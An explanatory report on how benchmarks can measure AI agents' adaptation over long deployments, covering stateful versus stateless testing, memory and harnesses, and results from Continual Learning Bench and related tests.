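# Measuring how AI systems adapt in open-ended, real-world settings over long periods

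## Agents, benchmarks and the proposal to measure adaptation

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress. Most benchmarks reset the system before each task, so their scores describe what it could already do when testing began. A smaller group of tests, many built since 2025, measures adaptation, meaning the improvement in a system's performance that comes from experience gained after testing or deployment began.

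*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews with cryptic table and column names. One question asks how many purchases in the electronics group are verified. An agent that starts every question from scratch needs two or three exploratory queries to find out that electronics reviews are in a table named g2_reviews and that a column named vrf marks verified purchases. Another agent, which can run on the same underlying model, needs only one query if it noted those facts during earlier questions. In the simplified example the paper uses to explain its design, the learning agent needs a quarter as many queries as the other agent by the tenth question.

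### What a static benchmark fixes

A static benchmark is a fixed set of independent tasks, the same for every system. The information needed to solve them does not change during the test. The system returns to its starting state before each task, and the score is based on end results, such as the share of tasks solved. GAIA, a set of problems for general AI assistants, and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, both work this way.

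The reset makes the order of the tasks irrelevant, so Asawa and colleagues needed to evaluate each from-scratch system only once per task. For systems that kept their experience, they usually averaged five runs and varied the order of the problems where the task allowed it, because a lucky or unlucky order can change what a system learns and when.

Removing the reset turns a static benchmark into a test of adaptation only if the tasks have something in common. Otherwise, a system that remembers the first task has no advantage on the second. Asawa and colleagues therefore require that the problems in a sequence share some structure that the system can discover only by working on them. Their coding task draws on SWE-bench material but uses 19 bugs from only two software projects, so knowing where the important code is helps with the next bug.

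### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It might run a query, read the result and decide what to run next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as calling tools, modifying state and adapting to intermediate results over many turns. This kind of adaptation may have no effect after the task ends. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) call an agent self-evolving only if its experience has a lasting effect on how it chooses its actions.

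A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the queries the model writes and puts the results into its next input. The harness also supplies the prompts and manages whatever the agent keeps from one step to the next. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes continuing confusion over the terms "harness" and "scaffold". Asawa and colleagues avoid the problem by using "system" to mean any combination of a model and a way of learning.

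A test of adaptation scores the model and its harness together, and the harness can affect the result a good deal. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six models under two harnesses on *Continual Learning Exam*, a test made of linked professional assignments. All six completed more of the test under one harness than under the other. A high score is therefore weak evidence about the model alone.

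### Where an agent can keep its experience

Suppose the database agent discovers that electronics prices are stored in cents while the other product groups use dollars. It can keep that fact in the model's weights, in the current context, or in external memory such as files.

The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. To store the fact in the weights, someone has to train the model further, for instance on a record of the earlier questions. The agent then doesn't need to look up the fact. But the person running the test needs access to the weights, and further training can damage what the model has already learned.

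Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or smaller pieces of text) that go into a model when it produces output. If the query that revealed the cents is still in the conversation, the model can use it on the next question without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. It is limited by the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Even below that limit, models can recall information less accurately as their context grows, according to studies cited in an Anthropic guide.

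As an agent's context window fills, the harness can replace older parts of the context with a shorter summary (compaction). It can also delete the results of old tool calls and keep the rest of the conversation. Either step may remove a detail that a later task needs.

Memory outside the model can be as simple as a text file. It has no such tight limit, but the agent (or the harness) must write a fact down and later bring it back into the context before the model can use it. Asawa and colleagues tested several arrangements. In one, the model rewrites its own notes at every turn, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next step. In another, the memory system Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for each new step.

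Agents are weak at moving information from context to memory. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents forecast news events over a simulated period of about three months. It reports that in long runs, agents commonly put off writing notes, lose evidence to compaction and then search for it again. The test's harness makes the agent update its notes before it can move to the next simulated day.

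Gao and colleagues point out that in older research on neural networks, a "memory" usually held past training examples, which the learning algorithm used to adjust the weights without losing old abilities. In the agents described here, the memory instead holds text that enters the context while the agent is working and directly affects its next action.

### The update rule

Zhao and colleagues put all of this into one formula:

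(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and s for the agent's state outside the weights, including its current context and stored memories. The experience e consists of the agent's actions, their results and any feedback on its work. U is the procedure that produces new weights and a new state from the old ones and the new experience. The index n counts updates, and one task may contain several.

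In the database case, e includes a query and a column of suspiciously large prices. The weights stay as they were, and s gains a note that electronics prices are in cents. When the weights do not change, the rule shrinks to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and all learning has to pass through s. This also gives an exact account of what the reset in a static benchmark does. With the weights and the harness fixed, the probability that the agent takes a given action depends only on s. A test that restores s to its initial value before each task closes the one route by which an earlier task could influence a later one. The agent may still learn within a task, but it cannot improve from one task to the next, however good its memory system is.

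The rule doesn't guarantee that an update helps. U may store a conclusion that is false or that becomes false when the database changes. Zhao and colleagues instead put the requirement in their definition of continual learning, which aims to improve performance on later tasks and preserve useful earlier abilities. Whether a given agent meets that aim has to be measured.

The formula also doesn't specify who decides what to store. Zhao and colleagues sort agents into five tiers. In the lowest, predefined rules determine what the agent learns from and when it updates. In the second, the agent makes those decisions itself while working on tasks that people have set. They think current products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are built on the predefined rules of the lowest tier but show early signs of the second. An agent might also revise how it takes notes, which would change how its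 later updates work. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for lasting changes that make an agent better at improving itself in this way, and don't apply it to the accumulation of facts about a task.

In their 2026 papers, Zhao, Asawa and Goel and their respective colleagues report test results only for systems with frozen weights. Zhao and colleagues kept the weights fixed in all 17 of their combinations of model and harness. Asawa and colleagues accept any learning mechanism in principle but have not yet evaluated methods that update weights, and Goel and colleagues mention further training on the incoming news as future work. This is probably partly because outside researchers cannot freely retrain the leading commercial models. The published scores therefore measure learning through context and memory, and don't show how well a system that updates its weights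 would do.

### From protecting weights to keeping notes

Early research on continual learning focused on neural networks' weights. In Zhao and colleagues' history, work in 1989 showed that when a network was trained on one task after another, later training could overwrite what it had learned first, because the tasks shared the same weights. This was called catastrophic interference. In the 1990s, researchers on lifelong and continual learning set the broader goal of accumulating knowledge so that earlier learning makes later learning easier. Methods for protecting old abilities in deep networks followed in 2016 and 2017. In 2020, work on large language models showed that a trained model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, with no change to its weights. From 2023, agents began to carry such material from one task to another. Reflexion kept written lessons from feedback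 on earlier attempts, and Voyager built up a collection of reusable skills. In the notation above, much of the work had moved from the weights, θ, to s.

### The proposal and its four parts

Goel and colleagues hope FutureSim's design will help researchers track AI systems' progress in "long-horizon open-ended adaptation" in the real world, over periods of several months. This aim combines four requirements, and a test can meet some of them without meeting the others.

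Adaptation is the thing to be measured. The other three describe the circumstances in which the system has to show it.

A task is open-ended when the goals, the steps or the possible answers are not all given, so the system must decide what to do. FutureSim agents choose which forecasts to revise and when, and they must come up with the possible answers themselves.

The horizon is the length of a task or run, and it means little without a unit. A single FutureSim run covers about three simulated months and can take about 4,000 actions, but neither figure measures how long a person would need to do the same work.

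"Real world" refers to the source of a test's material and of the changes in it. Goel and colleagues accept that games and simulated businesses are informative, but regard them as imperfect stand-ins for the real world because a designer or a model decides how they develop. In FutureSim, the changes come from dated news articles, so the events are real, but agents can only predict them, not influence them.

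Goel and colleagues classify several tests this way. The table lists six of them, and the horizon is the largest number of actions reported for a single run.

| Test | What the agent does | Can benefit from learning across tasks | Open-ended | Longest run (actions) | Reasoning about world events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Answers separate forecasting questions | No | No | 1 | Yes |
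| GAIA-2 | Carries out tasks in simulated mobile use | No | No | 25 | No |
| SWE-Evo | Develops software along the path of a real project | Yes | No | Not reported | No |
| BALROG | Plays games | Yes | Yes | 100,000 | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Acts in a simulated economy | Yes | Yes | 6,000 | No |
| FutureSim | Forecasts news events as articles arrive | Yes | Yes | 4,000 | Yes |

ForecastBench uses questions about real events but gives the agent only one action per question, while BALROG allows very long runs with plenty to learn, but only in games.

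A "yes" for learning across tasks means that a system could benefit from such learning, but the test may not measure how much the system learned. The last column also depends on judgement. Goel and colleagues give a "no" to KellyBench, where agents bet on Premier League football matches, because they are interested in forecasts of diverse, general events. They are also rating their own test, FutureSim, which is the only reproducible test with every property in their full comparison. Zhao and colleagues compare 24 benchmarks on nine different criteria, and only the Continual Learning Exam meets all nine. Such tables are more useful for seeing which properties each test has or lacks than for ranking the tests.

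The comparison by Goel and colleagues does not include Continual Learning Bench, which combines the parts in yet another way. It compares each system with a version of itself that keeps no experience, so it addresses adaptation more directly than most benchmarks. But its database agent answers questions set by others, within a fixed budget of queries. Asawa and colleagues also acknowledge that their sequences, on the order of tens of problems, are shorter than the longest deployments practitioners may care about.

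## Why a high score on separate tasks may say little about adaptation

Someone choosing an agent for months of work will usually find many static benchmark scores and few measurements of adaptation. The case against treating the scores as a substitute has four premises:

1. Static benchmarks use independent tasks and reset the system before each one.
2. Their scores therefore show what a system can do without experience of the environment it is working in.
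3. In a long deployment, a system's value also depends on how much it improves there.
4. What a system can do without that experience does not determine how much it will improve with it.

If all four premises hold, two systems can have the same static score but differ in how well they adapt. Static scores can still be useful, and even roughly related to adaptation. How closely they are related depends on the fourth premise, which we can settle only with data.

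### Two workers

Suppose an insurer hires two claims handlers who each decide 50 out of 100 claims correctly on their first day. One stays at 50. The other learns how the firm words its policies and which repair shops inflate their bills, and her score rises by five claims a month, reaching 80 after six months. A test on the first day would give both handlers the same score, and so would any later test that made them forget, before each claim, what they had learned about the firm.

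A third applicant decides 60 claims correctly from the start and never improves. The first-day test ranks him highest, and for a two-month contract he is the best choice. By the end of the fourth month, the learner has matched his total of correct decisions, and after that she is ahead. In general, a worker who starts at b and improves by g points a month averages b + gT/2 over T months. A static benchmark estimates b but not g, which matters more as T grows.

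*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) also argues that two AI agents that are equally able today may differ greatly in ability later, even if both get similar chances to learn.

The example supports the third premise, since the firm gets more from the learner over six months. It can't establish the fourth, because it assumes that people who start at the same level can learn at different rates. Perhaps people and AI systems that do well at the start also tend to learn quickly.

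### Learning inside a single task

One objection to the first premise is that agents do learn during static benchmarks. An agent fixing a bug in unfamiliar software has to explore the code, try a change, read the error and try again. As tasks get longer, this becomes more like getting used to a new workplace, and resetting the agent between tasks matters less.

Most static benchmarks count only the end result, so an agent that worked out the answer gets the same credit as one that already knew it. Most also leave little time for learning. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most evaluations use fixed rules and fairly short, isolated tasks, whereas agents in real use have to keep information and reuse it across sessions. If an agent learns something about a company's software on Monday that would save it an hour on Tuesday, its benchmark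 score stays the same. Some tests do measure part of adaptation. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, measures how agents acquire skill within one environment, according to Asawa and colleagues.

### What else a static score contains

The second premise looks too generous to static benchmarks, because a model may already have been trained on the tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions from prominent benchmarks often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. A high score may then partly reflect earlier exposure to the test questions.

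The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that a static score doesn't reflect anything the system learned from earlier tasks during the test. This is enough to support the rest of the argument. Having seen the answers to public coding questions doesn't show that a model can learn to navigate a company's private code.

Leakage is part of a separate criticism by Kapoor and colleagues, who think benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI systems can do.

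High scores can overstate a model's ability partly because the tasks must be graded automatically. Designers therefore have to specify each task exactly, and developers can then train models on tasks of the same kind. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a platform for training them. Even when the test questions stay secret, practice tasks may look very similar. Optimizing for a score can also make a model less useful. For example, always guessing raises results on multiple-choice medical questions but makes a model worse at supporting clinical decisions. Passing solutions may still not be good enough to use, since software maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench fixes that pass the automatic tests.

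Benchmarks can understate what an agent can do, partly because of obstacles that have little to do with the ability being tested. An agent capable of completing an online task may fail because a website blocks it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, or limits how many requests it can make. Budgets also restrict what benchmarks can test. Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, cost about $20,000. Repeating such a task hundreds of times would be too expensive, so benchmark tasks have to be smaller and cheaper. An average over many cheap tasks can fail to show what an agent could achieve with a large budget and a person to clear incidental obstacles.

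Kapoor and colleagues trace both errors to limited construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores capture the quality it aims to measure. For example, web tasks meant to measure an agent's ability to find information have low construct validity if the scores depend heavily on how many CAPTCHAs the agent meets.

Construct validity depends on the claim a score is used to support, so a benchmark can have high validity for one claim and low validity for another. A set of realistic, secret and carefully graded bugs might be a very good measure of how well agents fix isolated bugs in code they have never seen, but it would still be weak evidence that an agent will get better at maintaining one company's software over a year. Fixing every fault on Kapoor and colleagues' list would improve the estimate of b in the insurance example but would still give no estimate of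 g.

### New questions do not remove the reset

Test designers often respond to leakage and to scores near the maximum by replacing the questions. SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, all received successors in the two years before Kapoor and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. If designers write new questions after a model's knowledge cutoff, the answers cannot be in its training data.

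Suppose the test with the unfamiliar Amazon database from the previous section got a new database and 40 new questions every month, but the agent was reset to its starting state before each question. No model could have memorised the answers, but the agent also couldn't use what it learned on one question to answer the next, so each monthly edition would still test only how well it performs on its first day with a database.

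Kapoor and colleagues note that refreshing the questions also means that new scores cannot be compared with older ones unless someone runs the earlier models again.

New tasks can help test adaptation if the agent keeps what it learned from the old ones. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applies this idea to Terminal-Bench 2.0 to compare optimizers, which are programs that revise an agent to improve its results. An ordinary benchmark score shows whether an optimizer can improve the agent on the tasks available to it. The paper's test then adds tasks in phases and checks whether the earlier improvements survive, and whether further revisions build on them or undo them.

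Tests of adaptation also need unfamiliar material, because if a model already knows how the environment works, a rising score may show that it has remembered something rather than learned it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 20 text games with new or deliberately odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it learned in the next attempt. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same.

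These games could also leak into training data. If future models learn about the stolen lunch in training, they will start with higher scores and have less to discover. A test of adaptation may therefore need new material from time to time, but it tests adaptation because experience from earlier attempts helps with later ones.

### Whether improvement on the job matters

Work on agents in general supports the third premise. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that agents generalise poorly to unfamiliar environments, and that even the most capable models need further adaptation for particular tasks. Their survey counts any improvement after a model's initial training as adaptation, including retraining by its developer, so it covers more than agents learning while they work.

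*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments, on sequences of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. Scores rose as the agents gained experience, while scores without experience remained low. The benchmark was designed to test the use of experience, so its environments probably reward experience more than an average workplace would.

People disagree about how much this matters for AI in general. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning a huge bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him, and contrasts them with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

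A year later Patel himself set out the opposing case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describing it as the bet that AI companies are now making. They train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, across thousands of practice environments, and expect general skills to emerge, such as working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, models need enormous amounts of data only once, during training. How quickly they learn within a session matters more, and this has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a long enough context window could hold all six months, with no need to update the model's weights.

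The part about long contexts weakens the third premise less than it seems to. An agent that does better because its context holds six months of work has still improved through experience gained after deployment began, which is adaptation whether or not its weights change. Longer contexts would change where the agent keeps its experience, and might make adaptation easy and common.

The part about broad training is more serious, because a model might start a job with so much skill that it has little left to learn. Patel replies by distinguishing tasks whose results are easy to check from tasks that a model can practise many times. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same coding problem, each with its own identical copy of the software. A program can also check whether an agent ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same checkout.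 Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but they cannot build a replayable copy of a court case, an election or a new company, which may take months or years to produce a result. He argues that an agent doing such work has to learn from a small amount of real experience.

Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training in practice environments will carry over that far. He sees a warning sign in Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

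He also doubts that context alone can hold what agents learn. He calculates that Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context but stores only 0.075 bits in its weights for each token of training text, a difference of about 35 million-fold. He concludes that lessons from deployment must eventually go back into the weights in compressed form. The third premise doesn't depend on this argument, which is about the best mechanism for adaptation.

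The computer scientists Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed give a more general reply. Their "big world hypothesis", described on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximate picture of the world. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

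Most agents today may fail for other reasons. An agent that makes basic mistakes in its first hour may gain more from a better model than from a better memory. In the insurance example, this would mean that b is still too low for g to matter much. That may be true of particular jobs, and a buyer would then be right to look at static scores first. The third premise is only that improvement also counts, and that it counts for more as the deployment gets longer.

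### Adaptation as a by-product of general ability

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. Noticing a pattern, testing a guess and dropping it when it fails are general skills that help both on static benchmarks and in new environments. If broad training improves these skills together, static scores could be a convenient indicator of adaptation, even though they don't measure it.

Li and colleagues ran 11 models in the same harness and measured how much each improved between its early and late attempts. The six models with the highest average scores also improved most, and the weakest model, GPT-5 Mini, improved least. The difference may come from how the models used feedback. In the logs of a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini in one run kept picking by position on the menu and ignored the king's reactions, while Kimi K3 used them to decide which property of the food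 to test next.

Average scores and improvement match partly because the averages include the later attempts, when the models had already learned. Within the top group, the order also differs between the two measures. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 61.0 out of 100, and improved by 23.0 points, while Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 and improved by 25.2. Asawa and colleagues also got different rankings from scores and from gains.

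Singh and colleagues had agents play rounds of 16 chess games and revise their own notes and tools after each round. The agents were then scored on 12 other games whose results they never saw. Three models with very different starting scores gained similar amounts over 20 rounds. Claude Fable 5 went from 37.5% to 73.3%, Claude Opus 5 from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from near zero to 36.9%. On combined results across chess, Go and the board game Hex, Sol started below Claude Opus 4.8 and finished above it. The chess starting scores are rough because each rests on only 12 games.

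The amount a model learns also varies by game. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420. A single score for general ability cannot explain both large gains in chess and a loss in NetHack.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real version of the two workers. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, and arranges 100 of them per field so that earlier tasks can help with later ones. Each model ran once with a reset before every task and once with its experience kept. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the averages below cover the tasks on which both runs produced a valid answer.

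| Model | Average score with resets | Average gain from keeping experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.56 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.077 |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus scored almost the same without experience, but GPT-5.3-Codex improved considerably more with it. GPT-4o started far behind both and also improved more than Opus. A buyer could not have predicted this from the scores with resets alone.

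This comparison covers only three models, so it illustrates that static scores can mislead but can't show how often they do. Opus gained more than Codex in law and office work, so the overall order depends on the mix of fields. The harnesses may also have contributed to the differences, because Guan and colleagues used one based on OpenAI's Codex and another based on Anthropic's Claude Code. Some of the improvement may be shallow. Codex's score on healthcare questions that required an exact answer rose from 0.321 to 0.857, which could be partly because it learned the expected form of the answer.

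The clearest support for the fourth premise comes from keeping the model the same and changing only how it uses experience. Li and colleagues did this with Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Without any experience from earlier attempts, Kimi averaged 31.9 points and Opus 36.6. Subtracting those figures from the averages with experience gives the following gains:

| How the system uses earlier attempts | Gain, Kimi K3 | Gain, Claude Opus 5 |
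|---|---|---|
| Puts the complete records in its context | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| Revises its prompt and a helper program (EvoTest) | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Writes short lessons after each attempt (Reflexion) | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Builds a bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Saves procedures from successful attempts only (Agent Workflow Memory) | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Opus gained anywhere from 1.2 to 14.7 points, depending on the method. Kimi gained more than Opus with complete records, but less with short written lessons. Li and colleagues ran each game only three times per system, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the range of gains is wide.

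A benchmark that resets the system before every task cannot measure these differences. Its scores are probably a fair guide to whether GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 5.5 will learn more, but they are almost no help in choosing between two ways of giving the same model a memory.

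## Telling learning apart from ability the system already had

An agent that keeps its experience between tasks can improve, but a good final score doesn't show that it learned anything. The model may have started with most of the skill it needed, or the later tasks may have been easier. When experience does help, it can help in different ways.

### Three things called adaptation

A poker player sees her opponent raise and changes her estimate of his cards. After twenty hands she notices that he never folds, so she starts betting more whenever her own cards are strong. After years of playing strangers, she knows what to watch for and can read a new opponent in five hands.

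People use "adaptation" to mean belief updating, learning a hidden regularity of the environment, or getting better at learning. A poker player updates a belief when a new fact changes their estimate about the current hand. If they notice that an opponent never folds, they have learned a hidden regularity, which helps in every later hand against him. If they come to read new opponents faster, they are getting better at learning.

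A forecasting agent that lowers its probability of a ceasefire after reading about an attack has updated a belief. If it also discovers that deadlines in that conflict usually slip, it has learned a regularity. Showing that the agent is getting better at learning takes more than a rising score in one environment; researchers would have to place it in several unfamiliar environments and find that it learns the later ones faster.

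Some tests of "learning" measure something close to belief updating. In CL-bench Life, from Tencent and Fudan University, a model must learn from everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of behaviour to complete its tasks (Epoch AI, *CL-bench Life*). The model is given this material and doesn't have to gather it by acting. The test is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, despite the similar name.

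Researchers are also working on systems that get better at learning. In *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Shivam describes Dream-RSI, a Google project that turns the record of an earlier search for solutions into a simulator. The system can then test new search strategies against the recorded decisions and results without repeating the search. A better strategy might help with many later problems, unlike a stored solution, which may help with only one.

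The boundaries are not sharp. A note that electronics prices are in cents records a single fact but affects many later questions. Continual Learning Bench mainly targets regularities of this kind, and its published metrics don't separately measure improvement in the ability to learn.

### Chollet's case against measuring skill alone

The best-known argument for separating learning from prior ability comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks. The measure must also reflect how hard it is to generalise from that knowledge and experience to those tasks.

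Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge into a system, as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data. He gives the example of a simple lookup table that stores a very large number of video game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it returns the action for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well, but it would generalise no better than before.

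Skill is better evidence of learning ability in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would also help with other tasks. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill another way.

Chollet concludes that a test of general ability must control for prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. He still accepts skill scores for systems built for a single task. If someone wants a machine that only plays chess, its chess results are the right measure.

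His definition is open to dispute. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The weaker claim is enough for measuring adaptation, because we can ask how much an agent learned in a month without settling what intelligence is.

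Fully controlling for prior knowledge is difficult with commercial language models, because outsiders rarely know exactly what the developers trained them on. Researchers can instead look for environments whose details no model could know beforehand and compare each system with itself.

### How Continual Learning Bench creates something to learn

Asawa and colleagues take this approach in Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026. It has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems, with 301 problems in total.

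| Task | Problems | What the system can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Table names, units and other conventions | Correct answers with few exploratory queries |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Where the important code is and how to test it | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | An accurate map of the occupied channels |
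| Patient survival | 20 | Factors that affect survival in five differently designed studies | Better estimates than each study's overall average |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Chips won |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates, price effects and differences between cities | Accurate five-year sales forecasts |

A task must meet three criteria to enter the benchmark. It must have headroom, meaning that any system starts well below the highest attainable score, so the missing knowledge must be specific to the task. Its problems must have shared latent structure, or common regularities that nobody describes to the system. It must also have a learning mechanism, so that early problems produce evidence useful for later ones, such as error messages or an opponent's revealed cards.

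Two of the paper's authors checked each task against these criteria. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether its design was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps would be useful later, and whether performance should measurably improve. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. Their judgements about the design don't show that a person would improve at the task. According to Asawa and colleagues' project page, work on human baselines for some of the tasks is ongoing.

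The lack of human results matters most for the survival task, where the systems learned least. The agent gets no score between studies, so it has to find its mistakes by comparing studies that use different variables and biased samples of patients. The experts thought the structure was learnable, but until people have tried the task, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the agents and how much to the difficulty of the task.

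The database task also tests whether an agent can abandon what it has learned. After question 20, the designers migrate the database, which creates concept drift, a change that makes part of the agent's knowledge false. They rename one table and remove some of its rows, split dates into year and month columns, and add a new column for electronics prices. The old price column stays in place, so an agent that relies on its notes can run its usual query, receive no error and report an outdated price.

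Some changes are only apparent. In the radio task, five channels dominate the first 30 scans and later scans reveal eight more, but all 13 belong to the correct answer from the beginning. The agent has to add new channels without deleting those that have gone silent.

### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa and colleagues call a run stateful if the system keeps its experience and stateless if it starts each problem afresh. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

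gain = stateful score − stateless score

The subtraction removes much of the effect of prior ability. If a model already writes excellent database queries, that skill raises both scores. An unusually easy question also raises both.

Raw gains are hard to compare when systems start at different levels, because a system near the maximum has less room to improve. Normalized gain divides the gain by the room available:

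normalized gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. System A scores 0.40 without experience and 0.60 with it, while system B goes from 0.70 to 0.75. A gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, or 33% of its headroom. B gained 0.05 out of a possible 0.30, or 17%. A learned more by this measure, but B still scores higher.

The benchmark therefore also reports normalized reward, which replaces each system's own starting score with a common reference, the stateless score of GPT-5.4 with plain context. If that reference were 0.50 in the example, A's normalized reward would be 20% and B's would be 50%. A negative normalized reward means a system with experience did worse than the reference system without any.

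Normalized gain has been used before in education research, and Asawa and colleagues cite a 1998 survey of 6,000 physics students. The measure becomes unstable when the starting score is near the maximum. A system that rises from 0.95 to 0.97 captures 40% of its headroom, and one that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 has a gain of −100%. The headroom criterion exists partly to protect against such results.

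### When the stateless run distorts the gain

A system can have a high gain because it learned a lot or because its stateless run went badly. The survival task contains a clear example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the 12 tested systems and also the lowest score. Subtracting the published gains from the published scores gives the stateless results:

| System | Stateless score | Stateful score | Gain |
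|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notepad | −1.58 | −0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 with plain context | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

An agent could score zero by predicting the current study's average survival rate for every group of patients. With experience, Sonnet came closer to that simple method but still did worse. GPT-5.4 had the best score, although keeping its experience made no clear difference.

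A strong stateless run has the opposite effect. GPT-5.4 with a notepad scored 1.38 on the survival task without experience and 0.48 with it, a loss of 48% of its headroom. This result lowers its average gain from about 19% over the other five tasks to 7.8% over all six.

Each system had only one stateless run per task. The order of problems cannot affect such a run, but a language model can still answer the same problem differently from one run to the next. On the survival task, GPT-5.4's stateless scores ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 under the five arrangements tested, a spread larger than any system's gain on the task. Differences between the harnesses may explain part of this spread, and chance the rest.

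The paper's margins of error for each task's gains are the same as those for its scores, so they leave out the uncertainty about the stateless run. Repeating the stateless run five times as well would make small differences in gain much easier to interpret.

This problem hardly arises in the radio task. All 12 systems have a stateless total of about 19.8 out of 90, probably because without memory they can do little more than report the signals in the current scan. The systems therefore rank in the same order by score as by gain.

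### What the systems learned

Plain context keeps the full history in the model's input. The notepad and Mem0 are the memory arrangements from the first section. ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, with 95% confidence intervals where available. The third gives the gain on Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard. Costs are the averages in the paper.

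| System | Normalized reward (%) | Normalized gain (%) | Leaderboard gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, plain context | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 24.1 | $30.4 |
| GPT-5.4, plain context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.9 | $18.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 24.1 | $38.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 22.4 | $18.3 |
| Opus 4.7, plain context | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 19.5 | $49.6 |
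| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 15.6 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain context | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 15.5 | $7.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | 12.0 | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 7.7 | $62.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, notepad | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 8.1 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain context | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 3.6 | $15.2 |

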